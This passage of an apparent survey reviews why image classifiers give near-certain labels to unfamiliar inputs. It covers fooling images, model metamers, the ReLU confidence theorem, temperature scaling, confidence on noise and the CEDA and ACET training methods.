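| 48 CPPN images | AlexNet's first and second choices | 50% | 62% |
| 48 CPPN images | All 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| 8 static images | Which image fits the label? | 12.5% | 29% |
| 10 CPPN images | AlexNet's label and three random ones | 25% | 50% |
| The same 10 | AlexNet's label and three chosen to fit the image | 25% | 28.5% |
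| New static images | Which of three fits the label? | 33% | No better than chance |

For the test with 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. Dujmović and colleagues objected that this counts anyone who matches the machine on as few as two of the 48 images. By the same measure, 45% of people choosing at random would count as agreeing with it. None of the 335 people who saw all 48 labels matched AlexNet on as many as half of the images.

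Agreement also varied widely from image to image. One picture labeled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence, while agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance. The answer options matter too. AlexNet labeled an image with a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is an easy guess among random labels but much less so next to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

The experimenters chose those competing labels subjectively, to fit the image, so neither the 28.5% nor the 74% should be taken as the true level of agreement. But AlexNet also had "lighter" and "missile" among its 1,000 options, and it still gave "volcano" over 99% confidence. I think people often notice a feature that led to the label, but the feature fits many classes and they don't find it decisive.

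"Meaningless" is therefore too strong for many of the CPPN images. It seems about right for the new static images, which Dujmović and colleagues made by gradient ascent on AlexNet and ResNet-18. People didn't agree with the network's label significantly more often than chance on any of them. The researchers also tested 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labeled alike. When people chose among competing labels, they agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, so many networks can give a pattern the same label without people seeing the same thing in it.

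Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express this difference. This limitation helps explain why a golden blob gets the label "bagel", but not why it gets 99% confidence, since the softmax could have spread the probability over several classes of round, golden objects.

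### Inputs with the same internal features as a photograph

Fooling images come from a search for high scores, so they might be extreme cases. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead matched activations, the outputs of a network's units. They recorded the activations a photograph produced at one layer, then adjusted the pixels of a noise image until it produced nearly the same ones. They call the result a model metamer, after metamers, the pairs of physically different colors that look identical to people.

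If a metamer's activations match a photograph's at one layer, they also match at every later layer, so the network gives both the same label with about the same confidence. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories. Metamers made from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People did little better than chance on those made from the last layers of all ten standard vision networks tested, and many of these images looked like noise. Networks that recognize spoken words gave a similar result, with metamers that sounded like noise.

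Metamers are stronger evidence than fooling images that the problem isn't confined to extreme scores, because a metamer's features are as ordinary as those of the photograph it copies. A detector that measures distance in the features of the layer where the two match would therefore give them nearly the same score, however strange the metamer looks.

Other networks also usually failed to recognize the metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across many networks, people recognized the same metamers that other networks did. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network rather than necessary for the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since matching several networks at once made the images more recognizable. One odd exception was that groups of adversarially trained transformers could produce images that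 looked natural but scored low for recognizability.

### Images from adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training changes which images a search finds. For each training photograph, the method looks for the small change that most increases the loss, then trains the network to give the changed photograph its original label.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained ImageNet classifiers this way and then used gradients to maximize the score of a chosen class. This produced varied and often recognizable pictures of the class, such as dogs with faces and fur, even though one of the networks was only 45% accurate on ordinary photographs. The changes used in training had a length of at most 3 (as a vector of pixel differences), while the gradient search could move a distance of 40. Two ImageNet photographs are typically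 about 130 apart.

The starting points helped, because Santurkar and colleagues began each search with a random image drawn from a bell curve fitted to the photographs of the class, which already had roughly the right colors and layout. The method also reproduced whatever the classifier had learned, sensible or not. One network trained to distinguish horses from zebras seems to have associated "horse" with blue sky, and turning a zebra into a horse didn't work as expected.

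Using gradients to generate the images may account for part of the contrast with standard networks. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 proof of concept showing that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. So if gradient ascent on a standard network produces noise, that is weak evidence of what the network has learned. Adversarial training constrains the gradients because it uses them to compute the loss. The evolved images don't raise this doubt, because the search that produced them didn't use gradients.

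There is good evidence that adversarially trained networks use features that matter to people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to find changes of length 30 or less that altered what people reported seeing in a photograph. Random changes of the same size had no effect. *L-WISE* (2024) applies this by strengthening a category's features in images for people who are learning to recognize that category.

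### Better features or narrower concepts?

These results mainly show better features, which can develop without the concept becoming narrower. For example, in a linear classifier, one class might have 1,000 pixels that are each brighter by 0.01 and another 50 that are each brighter by 0.5. If every pixel has a weight of 1, the faint pattern adds 10 to the logit gap and the bold one adds 25. An attacker who can change each pixel by 4/255, or about 0.016, can subtract almost 16 from the faint pattern's contribution but less than 1 from the bold one's. Adversarial training therefore favors the bold pattern, which people can see. But if someone puts those 50 bright pixels on a blank background, the gap is still 25, and the classifier is still almost certain.

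Carter and colleagues found that a real network, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, also gave at least 99% confidence to sparse subsets of pixels that looked like nonsense.

Feather and colleagues explain why a robust network can still give familiar labels to strange inputs. Adversarial training teaches the network to give a photograph's label to its close neighbors, but doesn't directly teach it to withhold that label from noise far from every photograph. In their experiments, adversarial training made metamers more recognizable, but those from late layers were still harder to recognize than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't have significantly more recognizable metamers.

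There is some evidence of narrowing as well. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the acceptance regions of CIFAR-10 classifiers at a threshold of 90%. They started from many random noise images and followed the gradient until each one passed the threshold. Then they measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio,

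(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance in one of the independent directions. If the images vary equally in d directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is d.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Most of the images looked like noise, even with robust networks. A few from the most robust network were recognizable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from classes with especially low ratios. A moderately robust network produced only unrecognizable images.

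The drop from 3,060 to 250 probably overstates the narrowing. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90% excludes many real photographs along with the noise. Random noise varies about equally in all 3,072 directions, and a standard network becomes confident after only small changes to it, so the finished images keep most of that variety. The ratio therefore partly measures how close the region is to random noise. That distance is itself informative, and it was larger for the more robust networks. Earlier, Fort and colleagues had linked robustness to noise and other corruptions with larger regions, so the effect depends on the kind of robustness.

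Better features don't guarantee that a classifier's boundaries between categories match people's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers to favor different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority view of the other participants matched a person's choices at least 85% of the time.

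The experiment's design guaranteed the 50% average, because whenever a person agreed with one classifier in a pair, they disagreed with the other. The average therefore doesn't measure the general gap between classifiers and people. The experiment could have shown that one classifier was consistently closer to people than its rivals, but it didn't. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, give a better idea of the general gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were no closer to people than the others.

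## Why confidence grows without limit in ReLU networks

Oversized class regions can explain near-certain labels only if the top logit is also much larger than the others far from the decision boundary. In ReLU networks, this eventually happens as an input moves in almost any direction. Hein and colleagues proved it in a 2019 conference paper, and their proof uses little more than the shape of the function each hidden unit computes.

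"Far away" here means a large distance, whatever the content.

### An example with one input

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Take a classifier with one input x, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. Suppose that A's logit minus B's logit is

d(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

With two classes, softmax gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so the confidence depends only on how far d is from zero. When x is below 0, both hidden units output zero and d = −1. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active and d = 3x − 1. Above 1, both are active and d = 3x − 2(x − 1) − 1 = x + 1.

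| x | Hidden units that are on | d(x) | Likelier class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Neither | −1 | B | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | First | 0.5 | A | 0.62 |
| 1 | First | 2 | A | 0.88 |
| 2 | Both | 3 | A | 0.95 |
| 5 | Both | 6 | A | 0.998 |
| 10 | Both | 11 | A | 0.99998 |

If all the training examples had been between 0 and 2, none of them would have indicated the right output at 10. The network continues the line x + 1, which fits the examples just above 1, and the confidence rises with it. For every x below 0, however, the confidence stays at 0.73 because the line there has a slope of zero. The theorem has a condition that rules out this exception.

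### Linear pieces

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, which is an affine operation. Several affine operations in a row are equivalent to a single one, so without the ReLUs the whole network would be one affine function. A ReLU works as a switch. If a hidden unit's weighted total is positive, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it outputs zero. For any fixed setting of these switches, the network is again affine.

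For a network with one hidden layer, the logits are

f(x) = W₂S(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Vx + a.

Here W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, b₁ and b₂ are their constants, and S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying out gives V = W₂SW₁ and a = W₂Sb₁ + b₂. In a deeper network, V is a longer product of the same kind. Each row of V holds the slopes of one class's logit, with one slope per input. A slope is the amount the logit changes when that input alone increases by 1.

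For a given setting of the switches, each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, which requires its total to be positive or negative. Each inequality cuts the space in two along a flat boundary, so the inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N settings, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be enormous. Not every setting can occur, as *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) points out. The example above has two units but only three regions, because x cannot be above 1 without also being above 0.

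The proof depends on defining regions by the switches, because the set of all inputs on which the network computes the same affine function need not be convex. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) notes that much of the literature ignores the difference between the two kinds of region. For example, the function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 between x = 0 and x = 2. It is zero everywhere else, so the inputs where it is zero form two separate pieces. Defining regions by the switches separates these pieces, since all three units are off below 0 and on above 2.

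The result also covers convolutional and residual layers, because they are affine too. Hein and colleagues also include average pooling, max pooling and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative totals by a small slope instead of setting them to zero.

### Following a ray outward

As a number α grows, the point αx moves along a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin and passes through the input x. A convex region can contain only one unbroken stretch of a straight line, so a ray that leaves a region never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

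In this last region the switches no longer change, so each logit is a straight-line function of α. For class k it is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V, a_k is its constant, and ⟨v_k, x⟩ means multiplying each slope by the matching input and adding up the results. If m is the class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩, its lead over another class j is

α(⟨v_m, x⟩ − ⟨v_j, x⟩) + (a_m − a_j).

Barring ties, the first bracket is positive, so the lead grows linearly with α. Class m may start far behind because of the constants, but it overtakes every other class once α is large enough.

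The softmax probability of class m can be written in terms of its leads over the other classes:

p_m = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes).

As the leads grow, every term in the sum shrinks toward zero and p_m approaches 1. Once p_m is close to 1, adding 2.3 to every lead divides the remaining probability, 1 − p_m, by about ten.

The full theorem applies to a ReLU network that accepts any vector of d real numbers and computes f(x) = Vx + a in each region, where V and a depend on the region. If no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every x there is a class whose softmax probability at αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

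This class may differ from the one the network assigns to x, because it depends on the slopes in the last region, and the ray may cross many other regions first. The same argument applies to a ray that starts elsewhere, such as at a photograph, and moves in a fixed direction u, with u replacing x in the slope terms.

Rising confidence is sometimes correct. Suppose that inputs from class A follow a bell curve centered on 1 and inputs from class B follow one centered on −1, both with variance 1. If the classes are equally common, the exact logarithm of the odds in favor of A is 2x. At x = 50 the odds are e¹⁰⁰ to 1, so a network that is almost certain of A is right about which of the two curves produced the input. But neither curve would realistically produce a 50, and softmax cannot represent this.

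### When confidence levels off instead

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. If the two leading classes had the same slopes, the gap between them would stay constant and the confidence would level off below 1, as it does for inputs below 0 in the example. Hein and colleagues consider identical slopes hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway. They add that if this did happen in one region, the result would fail only there.

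Confidence in a ReLU network can stop growing far from the training data in two ways, and the one that relies on slopes cancelling is much more fragile. In the tent function, the slopes 1, −2 and 1 add up to zero above x = 2. If the tent were a logit difference, the confidence far to the right would be 0.5, so the network would be completely unsure there. But the cancellation must be exact. If training made the middle weight −2.01, the slope would be −0.01, and the confidence at x = 1,000 would be 0.99995.

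The exception that survives small changes to the weights arises when all the units in a layer switch off, because the output then stays constant. If a fully connected first layer has no more units than inputs, and its weight vectors are linearly independent, some input directions always switch off every unit. The theorem's condition, read literally, therefore fails for many small networks. The exception hardly matters in practice if such directions are rare enough. With 100 first-layer units whose weight vectors are at right angles to one another, a random direction switches off all of them with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 10³⁰.

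"Almost every" x excludes rays along which two classes tie for the lead even though their slopes differ. These rays run parallel to a decision boundary and together have zero volume. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) plotted the uncertainty of networks trained on a two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking crescents. Uncertainty was constant across most of the surrounding plane but kept changing in bands that followed the decision boundaries outward.

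Near a tie, the lead grows very slowly, so no single α, however large, makes a network confident about every input.

### Temperature and rejection thresholds

A common correction for overconfident networks is to divide all the logits by a fixed number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 10, the example's confidence at x = 10 falls from 0.99998 to 0.75. But the lead still grows linearly with distance after division by 10, so confidence returns to 0.99998 at x = 109. The temperature only moves the overconfidence farther from the data. It also lowers confidence near the data, from 0.88 to 0.55 at x = 1.

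In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) tested this on noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 2,000. They chose the temperature for each network that best fit a held-out set of familiar images. The table shows mean confidence over ten trials. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Training set | Familiar images | Familiar images, with temperature | Scaled noise | Scaled noise, with temperature |
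|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.5% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 95.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 78.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The temperature hardly changed the confidence on scaled noise, which was higher than on familiar images in every row. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on a random familiar image than on a random scaled noise image only 10% of the time with the temperature and 11% without it. In a version of the test with two CIFAR-100 classes and a scaling factor of 100, the temperature lowered the mean confidence on familiar images from 94.5% to 74.5% but left it at 100.0% on noise.

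A rejection threshold fails for a similar reason. It discards inputs that the network classifies with low confidence, but the network classifies inputs far from the training data with high confidence. In the one-input example, a threshold of 0.9999 would reject every input near the data and accept every input above about 8.2.

Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This is right for any rule that treats high confidence as a sign of familiarity, but too strong if "output" includes the raw logits. Along the rays the theorem covers, the top logit's lead over the others eventually exceeds any lead that occurred in training, so a rule that flags unusually large leads would catch inputs that are far enough away. It would miss a fooling image whose logits are in the usual range.

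### How much scaling it takes

The theorem does not specify how large α must be. To find out, Hein and colleagues generated images of uniform noise and looked for the smallest α, starting from 1, that brought a network's confidence to 99.9%. They repeated this 10,000 times for each network. The MNIST network was a LeNet and the others were ResNets, all trained in the ordinary way.

Scaling pushes many pixel values above 1, the normal maximum. The researchers therefore also brought the scaled images back into the valid range by replacing every value above 1 with 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

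| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Pixel values above 1 at that factor | 33% | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| Valid images above 95% confidence | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The middle row follows from the factor α, because a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability 1 − 1/α of exceeding 1 when multiplied by α.

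The scaling factors differ widely. A uniform noise image of MNIST size typically has a vector length of about 16. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives a length of 24, still less than the 28 of an all-white image, so the MNIST network becomes confident without the noise being scaled very far. On SVHN, the scaled noise is about 16 times as long as an all-white image.

The theorem doesn't predict the last row, because cutting off the high values moves an image off its ray and turns it into a different picture. At the median factor for SVHN, 96% of the pixel values become 1, so the result is nearly white with scattered darker or colored specks. The networks are also confident about such pictures. Training on noise can make high confidence harder to reach by scaling, but the theorem's limit still holds.

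### Inputs with a fixed range

One objection is that real images can't be scaled up without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every valid image is inside a box with one dimension per pixel value. A photograph whose brightest value is 0.8 can be scaled by at most 1.25.

The objection is correct about the theorem, which allows a ReLU network to be unsure about everything in the box except images like its training data, and to become confident on other inputs only outside the box. But the experiments with evolved images and cut-off noise show that ordinary training usually doesn't produce such a network. The theorem at most suggests a mechanism for these results, since the logits are also straight-line functions within each region inside the box.

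Because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, every ray eventually stays in one of them, though perhaps only very far out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks to reproduce curved functions and tested them outside the range of the training data. Along directions from the origin, the outputs became almost perfectly straight right away, and a straight line accounted for over 99% of their variation.

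They also proved a convergence rate for two-layer networks, under the idealized assumptions of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. At distance t, the difference between the network's slope and the slope's final value is at most proportional to 1/t, so the guaranteed bound is ten times smaller at ten times the distance. These networks predicted a number and used a squared-error loss, so the results support the mechanism but don't measure it in image classifiers.

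Many other kinds of data have no natural maximum, or have one that erroneous values can exceed. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) studied networks that use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Its two datasets contained about 21,000 and 38,000 stays, each described by 588 features, such as the minimum, maximum or average of a measurement over part of the 48 hours.

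To imitate corrupted data, the researchers multiplied one feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record and checked whether the model became less certain. They did this for 100 randomly chosen features. Larger errors should be easier to detect, but most models' uncertainty distinguished corrupted records from intact ones worse than chance, and it did even worse as the factor grew. A faulty value could thus make a prediction about a patient look more reliable.

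Two of the classifiers designed to estimate uncertainty did not follow this trend. One of them was poor at the original task. It scored 0.63 in predicting deaths on the first collection, where most of the others scored around 0.85 and chance is 0.5. Two models of how the records are distributed also did well on corrupted data.

### Smooth activation functions

Many newer networks, including most transformers, use smooth functions in place of ReLU. A common one is GELU, which multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Its output is close to t for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. A GELU network has no linear regions, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, and Ulmer and Cinà left this case open in 2020.

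Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured what such networks do far from their data. They trained one with 64 hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. Its output grew without limit in both directions, whereas a single GELU flattens out on one side. About half the units had positive input weights and produced the growth on the right, while the rest produced it on the left. The growth was linear, so at x = 200 and x = −200 the network gave about 1,100 and 1,180, where the correct answer is 40,000.

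Of 15 such networks with between 4 and 128 units, 14 had confidence that grew on both sides. In the other, training had left every input weight positive, so all its units switched off on the left and the output became constant there. This is the more robust of the exceptions to the theorem. It arose here in ordinary training, though in a network with only one input.

These networks predict numbers, but the theorem also extends to GELU classifiers. GELU and ReLU never differ by more than about 0.17. Replacing every ReLU in a network with a GELU therefore changes each hidden unit's output by a limited amount, and later layers can magnify these changes only by fixed factors. As a result, the logits change by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the input. Since the ReLU network's leads grow without limit, the GELU network's leads do too, and its confidence also tends to 1.

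The argument fails for networks with layer normalization, including most transformers, because layer normalization rescales the features of each input separately and can stop them from growing. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of unbounded growth to networks that predict a number and have no normalization.

### When only some inputs grow

In the original theorem, every input feature is multiplied by the same factor, but in practice often only one feature becomes extreme. This happened in the hospital experiment, and Ulmer and Cinà wrote their paper to explain such failures. They proved that a ReLU network also becomes certain when a single feature grows, if each class has a different slope with respect to that feature. They also assume that none of the slopes in the final region is zero. In a plot for the crescents, about 6% of the points violated that assumption.

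The analysis also extends to groups of networks, whose disagreement is often used as a sign of uncertainty. Far from the training data, each network's output probabilities settle at fixed values, so the group's uncertainty stops depending on distance. If three of five networks approach 100% confidence in one class and two in another, the averaged probabilities approach 60% and 40%, which is less confident than a single network would be. But if all five agree, the group is as confident as each network alone.

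*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) allows any subset of the inputs to grow. Its networks predict how severe a person's disease is from a brain scan and the date of the scan. The date increases as forecasts reach further ahead, while the numbers that describe the scan stay in their usual range.

The proof starts from the first layer, where each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs. If some inputs are fixed, their contribution to the sum is also constant, and adding it to the unit's own constant leaves an ordinary ReLU network that takes only the growing inputs. The original theorem applies to this network.

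This smaller network must satisfy the theorem's condition, a requirement that the published statement of the result leaves out. Suppose class A's logit equals some measurement from the scan and class B's logit is always zero. The two classes have different slopes, as the original theorem requires, but the date affects neither logit, so the confidence never changes as time passes. The classes must differ in their slopes with respect to the growing inputs, as in Ulmer and Cinà's result.

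Hoffmann and Klein report that networks reach the limit at practical horizons, only a few years beyond their data. They tested this first on simulated patients with ten levels of severity. The training data covered about 14 months, and the test dates extended more than four years to either side. A network that also received each patient's earlier scans and scores was 78% accurate inside the training period and 14% accurate outside it. Its calibration error outside, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence, was 0.64. In one plotted example, the network puts nearly all the probability on a single severity level at dates far from the training period.

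But the averages don't show that confidence had reached the limit. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it was at most 78% outside the training period. That is badly overconfident for a network that is right 14% of the time, but still well below 100%.

For the test on real patients, they trained networks to sort scans from 2005 to 2008 into three categories: normal, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. An ordinary network that saw only the current scan and its date had a calibration error of 0.10 on test scans from the training years. The error rose to 0.52 on 92 scans from 2016 to 2022 and to 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025, though there were only 11 of these.

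Here too the network was usually far from certain. Its average cross-entropy loss on the 2016–2022 scans was 1.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the correct category. A wrong answer given with at least 99.9% confidence has a loss of at least 6.9, so at most about a fifth of the network's predictions could have been wrong with that much confidence.

The errors could also have causes other than the growing dates, since the later scans come from new phases of the study and from people who had aged by a decade or more. Hoffmann and Klein's other ReLU network, which also used each person's earlier scans and scores, had calibration errors of only 0.22 and 0.28 in the same years. Their extension of the theorem covers both networks, so it can't explain why one was so much better calibrated than the other.

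## Confidence on noise, and training to lower it

The theorem about ReLU networks covers inputs very far from the training data, so it doesn't determine how confident a network will be about static with normal pixel values. Researchers have measured that confidence directly, and some have tried to lower it by adding noise to the training. In this section, "far away" mostly means unfamiliar in content, and large distances matter only for noise that has been scaled up.

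### Random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues made some of the first measurements of classifiers' confidence on noise in 2014. They used the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would put in none of the trained categories. For MNIST they generated 10,000 such inputs by drawing every pixel from a normal distribution with variance 1, and for CIFAR-10 they generated 1,000. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

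| Classifier | Training set | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate output per digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so maxout networks, like ReLU networks, are piecewise linear. The outputs of a radial basis function (RBF) network depend on how close the input is to certain stored points.

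Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the errors to most of these models responding linearly to their inputs. In a linear classifier with two classes, the logit gap is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If the pixels are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the weighted sum follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the length of the weight vector. If this length is 5 and the constant is zero, about two thirds of noise images have a gap of at least 2.2 in either direction, which gives at least 90% confidence. The noise doesn't have to resemble either class, and doubling its contrast doubles the gap.

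Softmax regression made fewer errors than the maxout networks, even though it is linear everywhere and they are only piecewise linear. So the steepness of the linear pieces must matter too.

The wrong labels were spread very unevenly across the classes. The MNIST maxout network labeled 45% of its misclassified noise images as 5 and none as 8. On CIFAR-10, half of the false positives were labeled frog, and none were labeled airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck.

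Hein and colleagues used smoother noise. They made half the images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform random values, then blurred them all and stretched the contrast so that pixel values again ran from 0 to 1. Ordinary networks had a mean confidence on this noise of 46% when trained on MNIST, 72% on SVHN, 83% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on CIFAR-100, which is especially high for a network with 100 classes.

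The MNIST figure is much lower than in other experiments. *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (2020) reports that ordinary MNIST networks generally classify a noise image with over 90% confidence. Hein and colleagues kept all pixel values in the normal range, blurred the noise and trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce overconfidence. Any of these could explain the difference. A single figure for confidence on noise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the noise was made.

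Larger and newer networks handle random noise better. *In or Out?* (2023) reports "unit tests" of ImageNet classifiers on simple synthetic images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs. For a vision transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, at most 2.2% of the images in either of two noise tests passed the threshold when the score was plain softmax confidence. No all-black, all-white or all-gray image passed. But 60.5% of the images with one other synthetic pattern passed on the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet.

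Detectors that examine a network's internal features can do much worse than confidence on such easy cases. Two of them accepted every black, white and gray image when applied to either ConvNeXt model. A broken or covered camera could produce images like these.

Features can also contain structure that the noise lacks. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) describes feeding white noise to eight transformers trained without labels, from the DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 families. In such networks, a few directions in the final-layer features form a spatially coherent pattern even though neighboring pixels in the noise are unrelated. This finding is about features, and a classifier built on them could still assign low confidence to the noise.

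### Noise adjusted to raise confidence

Low confidence on random noise can be misleading, because a small change to the noise may produce a confident label. Goodfellow and colleagues started from a random noise image and took one step along the gradient that raises the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. This worked in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. For airplanes, the hardest class, it worked 24.7% of the time, so a few tries with new noise would usually succeed. It always worked for trucks, even though the network had not mistaken any of the original noise images for a truck.

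"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that evolving images over thousands of generations was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. It argued that the elaborate patterns in the evolved images came from the search procedure and weren't needed to fool a classifier.

Hein and colleagues then searched more thoroughly, taking up to 200 small gradient steps from each of their smoothed noise images to raise confidence in whichever class was easiest. They changed no pixel value by more than 0.3. Mean confidence on the resulting adversarial noise was 100% for all four ordinary networks. A random familiar image got higher confidence than a random adversarial noise image at most 3.5% of the time. The 0.3 limit is about 40 times the change in the best-known adversarial example, but the adjusted images still did not visibly resemble digits or photographs.

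Chosen changes affect the score much more than random ones because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 weights, each of size m, and every pixel value moves by 0.3. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.3 × √3,072 × m, or about 17m. If every pixel value moves in the direction that raises the score, the change is 0.3 × 3,072 × m, or about 922m. This is about 55 times the typical random change, and random sampling will practically never produce it.

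Training a network on random noise has limited effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but changing a noise image by one gradient step still fooled it.

### CEDA and ACET

Hein and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to be unsure about noise. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training data. For a real image x with label y, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, −ln p_y(x). For a noise image z, it is the logarithm of the network's confidence c(z). Training minimizes

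average of −ln p_y(x) over the training images + λ × average of ln c(z) over the noise images.

With ten classes, ln c(z) is 0 when the network is certain and −2.3 when it spreads its probability evenly, so the second term pushes the network toward an even spread. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and used noise for half of each training batch.

The other method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), applies the same penalty to the worst image near each noise image. It replaces ln c(z) with

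the maximum of ln c(u) over all images u whose pixel values are each within 0.3 of those in z.

No formula gives this maximum for a deep network, so the method approximates it by a search:

1. Generate a noise image z.
2. Use the gradient to find which way to move each pixel value to raise the confidence, and move it by 0.0075.
3. Repeat this for 40 steps, keeping every value within 0.3 of its starting point.
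4. Update the weights to lower the confidence on the final image, along with the ordinary loss on real images.

The network changes during training, so the search keeps finding new weak points. At test time, Hein and colleagues ran the search for 200 steps, five times as many as in training. The table shows mean confidence.

| Training set | Noise, ordinary | Noise, CEDA | Noise, ACET | Adversarial noise, ordinary | Adversarial noise, CEDA | Adversarial noise, ACET |
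|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 72.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

Both methods gave unadjusted noise the lowest confidence that softmax allows, so testing on it alone would have missed CEDA's weakness against adversarial noise. CEDA gave almost no protection against such noise except on MNIST, where it did slightly better than ACET.

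Training with CEDA or ACET had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. On MNIST, it rose from 0.51% to 0.66% with ACET, or 15 more errors per 10,000 images.

ACET's low averages include some failures. On CIFAR-100, the search typically either reached 100% confidence or made no progress, so an average of 1.3% means it succeeded on about 3 noise images in 1,000. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 4.2% of adversarial noise images on MNIST, 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and none on SVHN. An attacker needs only one success and can start from any number of noise images.

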